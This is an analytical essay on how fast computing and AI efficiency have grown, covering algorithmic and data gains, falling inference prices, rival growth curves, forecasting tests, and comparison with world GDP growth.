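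Byrnes counts software tuned to particular chips separately, because the gains from tuning stop once a chip does useful work 100% of the time. These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts the share of time they spend on useful work from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but multiplying it by the growth in chips would overstate the laboratory's progress. Byrnes suspects that this explains part of the 4-fold yearly efficiency gain that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025.

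As a check, Byrnes looked at the cost of matching the largest GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy has since matched it for $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the total is fairly reliable. Excluding hardware, it is 100-fold, a log growth rate of 0.66 a year. That is about 1.9 times a year, far below 10 times.

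One commenter on the post listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments had not tested, and argued that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, alone doubled efficiency. A member of the Gundlach team replied that these techniques came after 2023 and so fell outside the study's period. Another reader objected to leaving out post-training, since it lets a small model do what previously required a larger one. This objection seems right if efficiency means the compute needed for a given ability, and it is a good reason to expect the all-in rate to exceed any rate the speedrun can show. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, raised the estimate for learning algorithms from three-to-fivefold to tenfold after the first round of comments.

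The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher reached a given score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute that two later families of models needed. Byrnes answered that Gopher had learned from about twenty times as much text from books. Either algorithms or data could explain the difference, and it is hard to separate their effects by looking at finished models.

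### Better data and distillation

Nearly six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the models' designs, which are not very different. Scale dependence may explain part of the discrepancy, and the other main candidate is the models' training text.

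Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) is the best-known argument that most of the progress came from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to write more. Surge AI, which supplies such material, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Companies probably wouldn't spend that much on data if it made no difference, but their spending doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge also thought that design changes had begun to matter more again by 2025.

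For the newest estimate, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain.

Changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, about three times as much. The separate gains overlap, as in the ablation experiments, so multiplying them gives too high an estimate. Still, 1.57-fold a year is a log growth rate of 0.45, about 15 times that of world GDP.

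Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not carry over to large models. A small model can store little of its training text, so it benefits a lot from careful selection. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with several passes through a small, clean collection. Many design changes are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited.

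Karpathy's reconstructions of GPT-2 also suggest that the gain depends on model size. With better data, the smallest model matched the original's test score on about a tenth of the text, while the largest needed nearly a third. Gundlach doubts that better text explains all of even this saving. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 about ten times over on the same small collection, and training once on a larger collection of the same quality would have been more efficient. Allowing for this, Gundlach puts the saving from quality alone at a factor of 2 to 4.

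The estimates also depend on how performance is measured. The new datasets contain a lot of educational material, which helps models answer exam questions more than it helps them predict ordinary text. That may be one reason estimates based on test scores tend to be higher than the 2024 estimate, which used loss.

Distillation, a more extreme way of improving the data, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied for about 3% of the training compute, a gain of roughly 33-fold. This excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation lets followers catch up with less compute, but a laboratory that already has the best model has no better one to copy. According to Byrnes, distillation also explains much of the fall in the price of running a model.

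The benchmark study provides little evidence that distillation explains the fastest estimates. Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled from their estimate of 6 times a year, and including them lowered it to 5. The check is imperfect because companies often don't disclose which models they distilled, so some of the remaining models may have been partly distilled too.

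## What it costs to run a language model at a fixed level of performance

Training a language model is a one-time expense, but running it costs money every time it answers a question. The running cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the answer. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text that averages slightly less than a word. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. The amount of training text greatly affects the cost of training but does not change this figure.

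### Spending more on training to run for less

A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one and is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and 1 cent per answer to run, and a smaller model of equal ability costs $100 million to train and 0.1 cents per answer. The extra $90 million pays for itself after 10 billion answers. If the smaller model costs $1 billion to train, the extra spending pays for itself after 110 billion answers. A popular chatbot might produce that many, but a research model would not.

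The price of an answer can therefore fall without anyone finding a better method. Developers have had more reason to make this trade as AI use has grown, so it probably explains part of the recent fall in prices. The smaller model would look like a step backwards in training efficiency, because it took more compute to reach the same ability.

### Three factors in the price

Allowing for sellers' margins adds a third factor to the earlier formula for the price of a fixed result:

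price per answer = operations per answer × hardware cost per operation × markup

The markup is the seller's price divided by its cost.

Operations per answer can fall because the model is smaller or because it uses fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is a rate of about fivefold a year.

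Better serving software also lowers the cost. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which makes better use of the chip. Outsiders usually can't observe any of this, so they estimate the first factor as what remains after dividing out the other two.

The markup can't keep falling for long. A seller that charges five times its costs can cut its price fivefold, but any further cut would make it lose money on every answer.

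When a model's price falls, it is often hard to tell whether the provider has become more efficient or accepted a thinner profit margin. In July 2026, three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest one, Luna, by roughly 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the company credited more efficient serving systems, but was also under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If more efficient serving were the only cause, the two prices would probably have fallen by more similar amounts, although efficiency gains can differ between models of different sizes.

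### Dividing out hardware and margins

*The Price of Progress* is the most careful attempt to separate the three factors. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and uses three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The researchers recovered old token prices from archived web pages, taking the cheapest seller of each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on each test. They then fitted

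ln(price) = a + b × score + c × t

where t is time in years and the score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

The researchers fitted the same equation to open-weight models alone to separate the effect of profit margins from that of technology. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The researchers then divided the result by the improvement in hardware.

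| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Thinner margins (5.3/4.6 and 11.7/4.7) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Less computation per answer (4.6/1.43 and 4.7/1.43) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, less computation per answer accounts for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mathematics test. (On SWE-bench Verified, the overall fall was 4.7-fold, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes no fall at all.)

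The study's hardware factor looks slightly wrong. It divides by 1.43, which corresponds to hardware costs falling by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI figure it cites is a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which means dividing by 1.3. Using 1.3 gives 3.5 for GPQA Diamond, and using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 gives 3.1, so the correction makes little difference.

A more serious problem is that all these hardware figures count peak operations, so they miss improvements in memory. Figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that each unit of computing power recently became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents in one year. If chips had improved in the same way in 2024–2025, hardware would account for a factor of about 2.5, leaving a factor of only 1.8 for reductions in computation per answer.

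The choice of models affects the result even more. When the researchers included every open-weight model, not just those that offered a better score or a lower price, the computation factor fell to 1.9 on the mathematics test and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. A factor below 1 means computation per answer rose. The restricted sample is right for a buyer who always picks the best value, but it doesn't describe the typical model.

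The price also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. In the top band of GPQA Diamond scores it fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band. Measured gains in image recognition depended on the target level of performance in much the same way.

### Newer price series

In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, using data from 2023 onwards. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token.

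| | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests | 47% | 13 | 2.5 |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7 to 9.5 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16 to 19 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75 | 4.3 |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The last two rows are averages over the five tests, three of which show the slowdown. The slowdown may occur because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but Emberson and Roodman did not test this. Since the rate changes so much with the age of the achievement, the 13-fold average depends on how many recent achievements it includes.

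Their most striking example is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. An OpenAI model from January 2025 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about 30 cents each, and GPT-5.6 Luna later did as well at $0.0004 each. Luna's price cut probably accounts for a factor of five, because $0.0004 buys about 330 output tokens at the reduced price of $1.20 per million but would have bought fewer than 70 at the old price, which is very little for a hard science question. The price cut may therefore explain about a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI claims a smaller gain for Luna, saying that it matches the performance of year-old leading models at about 6% of the cost per task. That is roughly a 17-fold fall in a year.

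Some charts show the price of AI falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years. *The price of AI is crashing* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the part before 2023 is an extrapolation.

An earlier study by Epoch AI found even faster price falls, of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. It used the price per token and ignored the number of tokens, so it missed the extra cost of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI has since said the study is not ideal evidence, partly for this reason.

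The price per token falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which are 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold declines per year. These rates don't reflect improvements in the models, and a cheap model in 2026 is far better than a cheap model in 2023. Silicon Data's token index, which *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* reports at 97 cents per million tokens on 1 September 2026, doesn't reflect these improvements either.

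*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the price of AI from the cost of the computing behind it. It multiplies an annual hardware gain of 1.5 by an algorithmic gain of 3 and concludes that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least 4-fold a year. A 13-fold annual fall in price exceeds the product of those gains by a factor of about 2.9, which compounds to 24 over three years. Thinner margins can't account for all of this gap, because sellers in 2023 would have had to charge at least 24 times their costs. More likely, computation per answer fell more than threefold a year on these tests, through better methods, heavier training of small models, or training aimed at the tests themselves.

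### A pooled estimate of efficiency

To model how AI might speed up AI research, Tadepalli calculated a single rate at which the inference compute needed for a fixed task falls. The rate is a weighted average of four estimates.

| Source of estimate | Log growth rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models, GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute, language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
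| Training compute, image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Retraining experiments, gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | |

A rate of 0.92 means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The range is 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

The 1.17 is the logarithm of the 3.2 from *The Price of Progress*. It gets half the weight because it is the only one of the four estimates that concerns running a model. But it rests on just 35 price observations over 19 months, and a model can appear more than once if its price changed. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Because the sample was so small, Tadepalli added the other three estimates, which cover about a decade and measure operations directly. They are imperfect substitutes, since a method can reduce the operations needed to train a model without reducing those needed to run it.

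The range probably understates the uncertainty. Tadepalli set its width by averaging the error margins of the individual estimates, which doesn't account for how far apart the estimates are. The estimate of 0.09 lies well outside the range. It is also odd to include, because it leaves out the switch to transformers and every other gain that grows with scale. Without the 0.09, the weighted average would be 1.08, or 2.9-fold a year.

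### Training aimed at the tests

Tuning models to well-known tests seems to explain little of the measured gain in training efficiency, but it could distort estimates of running costs more, because cheap models may benefit most. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem less robust on other tasks.

Test-specific training inflates the measured trend only if it becomes more common or more effective over time. If it lets a model match the score of one that costs m times as much to run, and m stays the same, then old and new prices are too low by the same proportion and the measured rate of decline is correct. Over three years, m would have to grow about 18-fold for the true fall to be 5-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and about 2,200-fold for there to be no true fall at all. This supports the view in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but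 human thought remains priceless* that test-specific training cannot explain the whole decline.

Two rough calculations indicate the size of the effect. Ho and colleagues found in their benchmark study that models did better on publicised tests by about a fifth of a year's progress. With prices falling 13-fold a year, that is a factor of 1.7, and if it had all built up over three years, the true rate would be about 11-fold a year. Prices also fell faster in mathematics, where developers advertise their scores heavily, than in games. If test-specific training explained that entire gap, the true rate would be the 7-fold to 9.5-fold a year seen in games, though models may simply have improved more at mathematics. Both calculations leave most of the decline intact.

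A fixed test score is not the same as a fixed amount of useful work. When Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of test results. Users also save less than these figures imply, because they don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears.

### Why spending per task can still rise

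The cost of running the best available model has risen, even though the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen. *The Price of Progress* finds that this cost grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year on the same three tests. The best models are often larger, and they write much longer chains of reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

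Reasoning models make it easy to spend more, because their accuracy on many tasks improves the longer they work. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the cost of testing AI, describes this as in tension with the falling price of a given level of performance. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

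Users also move on to harder work. A firm might pay 1 cent for a model to summarise a letter, using 2,000 tokens. A year later the same summary costs 0.1 cents, but the firm now uses the model to review a large set of contracts, which takes 2 million tokens and costs $1. Its spending per task has risen 100-fold, although the price of the original task has fallen tenfold.

Higher spending accounts for some of the improvement in test scores too. The best scores rose 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores on GPQA Diamond, and 12% to 14% faster on the mathematics and software tests. Among models that cost less than a fixed amount per run, progress on GPQA Diamond had levelled off by late 2025. On the other two tests, models on small budgets improved about as fast as those without a limit.

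## Whether the growth is exponential

Even a curve that is speeding up or levelling off has an average growth rate over a given period. Growth is exponential only if that average is roughly the same whichever years it covers.

### The rival curves

| Curve for efficiency E | Log growth rate | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | no limit, but finite at every date |
| Double exponential | rises by the same percentage each year | the same, but much faster |
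| Hyperbola, E = A/(T − t)^q | q/(T − t), which rises ever faster | infinity at date T |
| S-curve with limit L | about g × (1 − E/L), which falls to zero | levels off at L |
| Chain of exponentials | constant between breaks | depends on the next break |

Several S-curves can also follow one another, as those of vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits did. On a logarithmic chart, the series may look like a single exponential or a chain of them.

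Ten years of data are rarely enough to tell an exponential, a double exponential and an S-curve apart. Suppose three technologies, one following each curve, all start with an efficiency of 1. The exponential grows at a constant rate of 0.40 a year. The double exponential's growth rate starts at 0.36 a year and rises by 2% a year. The S-curve's growth rate starts at 0.40 a year, and its efficiency levels off at a million.

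| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| 30 | 160,000 | 2.7 million | 140,000 |
| 50 | 490 million | 27 trillion | 1 million |

In the first ten years, the curves differ by at most about 11%. Real data vary too much to show a gap that small. For example, two AI chips on sale in the same quarter of 2025 differed 18-fold in performance per dollar. By year 50, the double exponential is about 56,000 times as high as the exponential, which is nearly 500 times as high as the S-curve.

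The S-curve also gives little warning. In year 30 it can rise only another sevenfold, but it is still growing at 0.34 a year.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

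In this model, computing speed per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, so dW/dt = c₂V, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which makes its growth exponential, and knowledge and speed both have a constant log growth rate of c₁c₂.

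Kurzweil then brings in N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that these grow exponentially too: N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on speed multiplied by resources:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which grows exponentially at the same rate as resources, so W is a double exponential.

The result depends on strict proportionality. Suppose that, with constant resources, knowledge grows in proportion to W^a instead of W. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, as Kurzweil points out. If a is below 1, knowledge grows only as a power of time, and its growth rate keeps falling.

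Kurzweil considers a = 1 conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects, but he rules out the infinite case because matter and energy seem to be finite. A double exponential would reach the same physical limits a little later. Inventions may get harder to find, which would put a below 1. Exponentially growing resources would then produce only a plain exponential, with efficiency's growth rate settling at c₄/(1 − a). If a is 0.5 and resources grow at 0.20 a year, this rate is 0.40 a year.

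According to Kurzweil's appendix, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by 2005, so its growth rate roughly tripled in a century. In the model with a = 1, a tripling requires resources to grow by only about 1% a year. If resources had just kept up with a world economy growing at 3% a year, the growth rate of computing would have risen 20-fold. By Kurzweil's estimate, resources for computing had reached about a trillion dollars a year, so they must have grown faster than the economy. Either a was well below 1 or the equations leave out something else that slows progress.

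The forecast has also failed so far. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to twentieth-century machines and extended it to predict that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. In Epoch AI's price series, $1,000 of the AI chips sold in early 2023 bought about 7 × 10^13 8-bit operations per second, about 140 times fewer than he predicted. By the end of 2025 the shortfall had more than tripled, because the fitted curve was growing at almost 0.8 a year and the chips' performance per dollar at about half that rate. Kurzweil did not define a calculation precisely, but counting 8-bit operations already favors his forecast, and inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two.

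### A century of records

A plain exponential also fails over a long enough period. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested it on six measures: the density of data storage, the capacity of communication cables, the speed of calculation, and each of these per dollar. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting values, so each series shows the best performance reached by each date.

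They fitted a family of curves with one adjustable shape parameter. The curve is exponential when the parameter is zero and hyperbolic when it is negative. A hyperbola's doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. The fitted parameter was negative for all six measures, and each result was statistically significant. Each hyperbola reaches infinite performance on a particular date, but the margins of error are too wide for the dates to be useful.

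Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponentials joined at a single break, which explained the data about as well as a hyperbola or a double exponential. This model, too, beat the plain exponential on all six measures. On a score that penalises extra parameters, it did slightly better than the hyperbola on five of the six, while the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four. None of these differences was large enough to show which of the three models is best.

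For calculation, the obvious place for a break is the 1940s, where Nordhaus found one. But choosing breaks by eye is risky, and the paper quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by selecting the segments. The researchers therefore let the computer place each break, and they don't interpret the breaks as technological revolutions. They also warn that anyone who allows one change of trend has no reason to rule out another. Progress in ordinary processors did later slow, but the researchers' data come from a 2006 compilation, which is too early to show it.

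### Wright's law

All of these curves treat progress as a function of time, though time alone doesn't improve anything. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the industry has already built. Wright's law is

cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.75, cost falls by about 41% with every doubling. People usually explain this as learning by doing.

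Wright's law and a steady exponential become indistinguishable if production also grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production is x = A × e^(nt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wnt)

This is an exponential decline at a rate of w × n a year. If production grows at a rate n of 0.60 a year and w is 0.75, cost falls at 0.45 a year. A chart of cost against time would look the same whether time or growing output caused the decline. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence decades ago.

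The two laws give different forecasts only when production's growth rate changes. If that rate dropped from 0.60 to 0.03 a year in this example, the decline in cost would eventually slow to about 0.02 a year under Wright's law but continue at 0.45 under Moore's. Such changes are rare in the historical data, and even where they occur, cause and effect are hard to separate because lower prices also make people buy more.

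### How well the trends forecast

A curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested forecasts by hindcasting on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date, then compared its predictions with what happened next.

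They compared six laws, including Moore's, Wright's, one in which cost depends only on the current year's output, and several combinations. Wright's law forecast best, but only slightly better than Moore's, whose disadvantage at long range was on the edge of statistical significance. Nordhaus's combination of the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it. Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially for nearly every technology, and the measured values of w were close to those that Sahal's argument implies.

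*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reached much the same result with a different statistical method. When Moore's law predicted too high a cost, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount.

Errors grow with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, and found that the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 a year. Their data for solar electricity ended in 2009. They forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way. For 2030, the expected error was a factor of five.

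Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so a technology that falls behind its old trend line has no tendency to return to it. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the average squared error in the logarithm of cost is approximately

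K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ comes from future shocks and the τ²/m from error in the estimated drift. (With few past changes, there is also a small correction for not knowing K.)

Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies with a clear trend of improvement, using 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with τ about as the formula predicts but were roughly twice as large as predicted, because good years tend to follow good years. Allowing for this made the theory fit the data. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, as expected if each technology's growth rate were fairly stable over that time.

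For computer hardware, they found these average rates:

| Technology | Years of data | Log decline in cost per year | Typical yearly shock, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Computing is unusual more for how fast it has improved than for the shape of its curve. Apart from laser diodes and DNA sequencing, everything else in the sample improved at 0.12 a year or less.

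The transistor figures, with the allowance for runs of good and bad years, give a ten-year forecast of a 150-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of about three. The corresponding growth rate is 0.50 a year, with a 95% range of about 0.27 to 0.73, and even the low end is nine times the growth rate of world GDP. Because the range is so wide, a decade of growth at 0.30 would be weak evidence that the underlying trend had changed.

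The errors aren't consistently in one direction. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, where there are fewer technologies to check. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such tests, describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which every method predicted slower progress than occurred. The review also describes a Moore's law forecast based on transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014–2018 fell within its margins of error.

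These tests support extrapolating a trend for 10 or perhaps 20 years, but they are much weaker evidence about the next 50. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

### Whether hardware growth has peaked

In *The future of growth* (2017), the writer Magnus Vinding thinks the fastest growth in computing may already be over. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that computing power that doubled every two years would reach the limits of physics within about 250 years. Growth must therefore slow to almost nothing at some point, so some period must have the highest growth rate in history. Vinding suggests that computing power grew fastest from around 1990 to 2005.

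The case for a peak has to rest on measured growth, though, because a distant limit doesn't show that the peak has passed. An S-curve hardly slows until it gets close to its limit, and even if it is slowing, a new technology may start another S-curve.

Measured hardware growth mostly supports Vinding. Nordhaus's price series grew fastest between 1985 and 1995, ordinary processors improved much more slowly after 2005, and operations per joule have grown more slowly since about 2000. Growth may slow further, since Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* quotes a 2022 industry roadmap forecasting that transistor size will level off around 2028.

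Vinding's main additional evidence is weaker. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The speed of the 500th machine grew exponentially from the early 1990s to 2010, and the speed of the fastest did so until about 2013. Both then fell behind the trend. When the paper was written, the whole list combined was slower than the old trend implied for the fastest machine alone. But a supercomputer's speed depends on its budget as well as its efficiency, so the slowdown could mean only that governments stopped buying ever larger machines, while AI companies have certainly been buying them.

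Vinding also wrote that the growth in computation for the largest AI training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018. That is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, though most of this growth, too, came from higher spending.

Hardware is only part of computational efficiency. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) treats efficiency as the product of gains from chips, lower-precision numbers, model design and the software that coordinates the machines. Lu argues that better transistors no longer account for most of the improvement. The paper compares the 16-month doubling in image recognition, a log growth rate of 0.52 per year, with a 280-fold fall in the price of one level of language-model performance between late 2022 and late 2024, a rate of 2.8 per year.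 As Lu acknowledges, these measure different things, and AI has no single rate comparable to Moore's law.

These gains show that overall efficiency is growing quickly in AI, but not that it is growing faster than before. Algorithms were also improving in the 1990s, so a fair comparison has to include algorithmic gains in both periods. In mixed-integer programming, solvers improved at a rate between 0.26 and 0.64 a year in the decades around 2000. Adding Nordhaus's 0.74 for hardware in the 1990s gives a total of 1.0 to 1.4.

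For training language models today, AI chips contribute 0.40 a year. Better training recipes and data add 0.45 on the lowest estimate and 1.10 on a middle one, for a total of 0.85 to 1.5, which is about the same as the total for solvers. Only the higher estimates would put AI clearly above solvers. For example, Anson Ho's guess of a tenfold gain each year would bring the total to 2.7. So the peak in hardware growth looks real, but whether growth in total efficiency has peaked depends on which estimate of AI progress is right.

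Vinding also argues that progress in software seems to depend largely on progress in hardware, in which case algorithmic progress should eventually slow down as well. But researchers need computing power for their experiments, and they can get more of it by spending more, as AI companies have done while chips improved at a moderate pace. A slowdown in chip progress would affect algorithmic progress sooner if spending stopped growing.

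### Constant, rising or falling

No single curve describes every measure of efficiency.

| Measure | Growth rate over time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar, 1850–2006 | rising, in steps | 0.03 or less before the 1940s, then 0.37, then 0.64 after 1980 |
| Ordinary processors per dollar, 2000–2022 | falling | 0.45, then 0.21, then 0.03, with signs of a partial recovery |
| AI chips per dollar | roughly constant since the early 2010s | 0.28 over the whole period, 0.40 since 2023 |
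| Operations per joule | falling, then constant | 0.44 from 1946 to 2009, about 0.3 since 2000 |
| Exact algorithm for one problem | falling to zero | a few jumps, then none once the best method is known |
| Solvers and chess programs | too inconsistent to tell | the rate depends heavily on the method of comparison |
| Training compute for a fixed ability | too short to tell | estimates from 0.45 to 3.0 |
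| Price of a fixed AI result | too short to tell | about three years of good data |

The acceleration in the first row is too large to be noise. If yearly shocks were as large as those for transistors, the difference between two periods of about 30 years would have a standard error of less than 0.1. The rise from 0.37 to 0.64 is about three times that. The conclusion about AI chips is less certain. Coyle and Hampton found that improvement in graphics processors slowed after 2015, while Epoch AI found faster growth after mid-2024, which may reflect only one new generation of chips.

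For training compute, the usual methods fit a single rate to all the years, so they can't show whether the rate is constant. Even a steady rate would be hard to interpret, because some of the improvement depends on scale.

The price of a fixed AI result is probably the noisiest measure. Across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, the typical yearly shock was about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If the same ratio holds for AI prices, which fall much faster than anything in their sample, then a decline of 2.5 a year measured over three years has a standard error of about 1.1, so the true trend could easily be half or one and a half times the measured one.

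Within those three years, the decline for each test score seems to start fast and then slow down. The average decline stays high because models keep reaching new scores, for which the decline is still fast.

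## Whether computing efficiency has been held to the pace of world GDP

World GDP has grown at a log rate of about 0.03 a year in recent decades. Most measures of computing efficiency have grown at least several times as fast, so the simplest version of the GDP bound, that efficiency has grown no faster than the world economy, is false.

### Measured rates beside world GDP

| Measure | Period | Log growth rate per year | Multiple of 0.03 |
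|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 1850 to the 1940s | 0.03 or less | 1 or less |
| | 1945–1980 | 0.37 | 12 |
| | 1980–2006 | 0.64 | 21 |
| Ordinary processors per dollar | 2000–2005 | 0.45 | 15 |
| | 2005–2015 | 0.21 | 7 |
| | 2015–2022 | 0.03 | 1 |
| AI chips per dollar | since the early 2010s | 0.28 | 9 |
| | 2023–2025 | 0.40 | 13 |
| Operations per joule | 1946–2009 | 0.44 | 15 |
| | since 2000 | about 0.3 | 10 |
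| Median textbook algorithm, n = 1,000 | since 1940 at the earliest | 0.06 | 2 |
| Mixed-integer programming, algorithms only | 2001–2020 | 0.21 | 7 |
| Training compute for a fixed ability | since 2012 | 0.45 to 3.0 | 15 to 100 |
| Price of a fixed language-model result | since 2023 | 2.5 | 83 |

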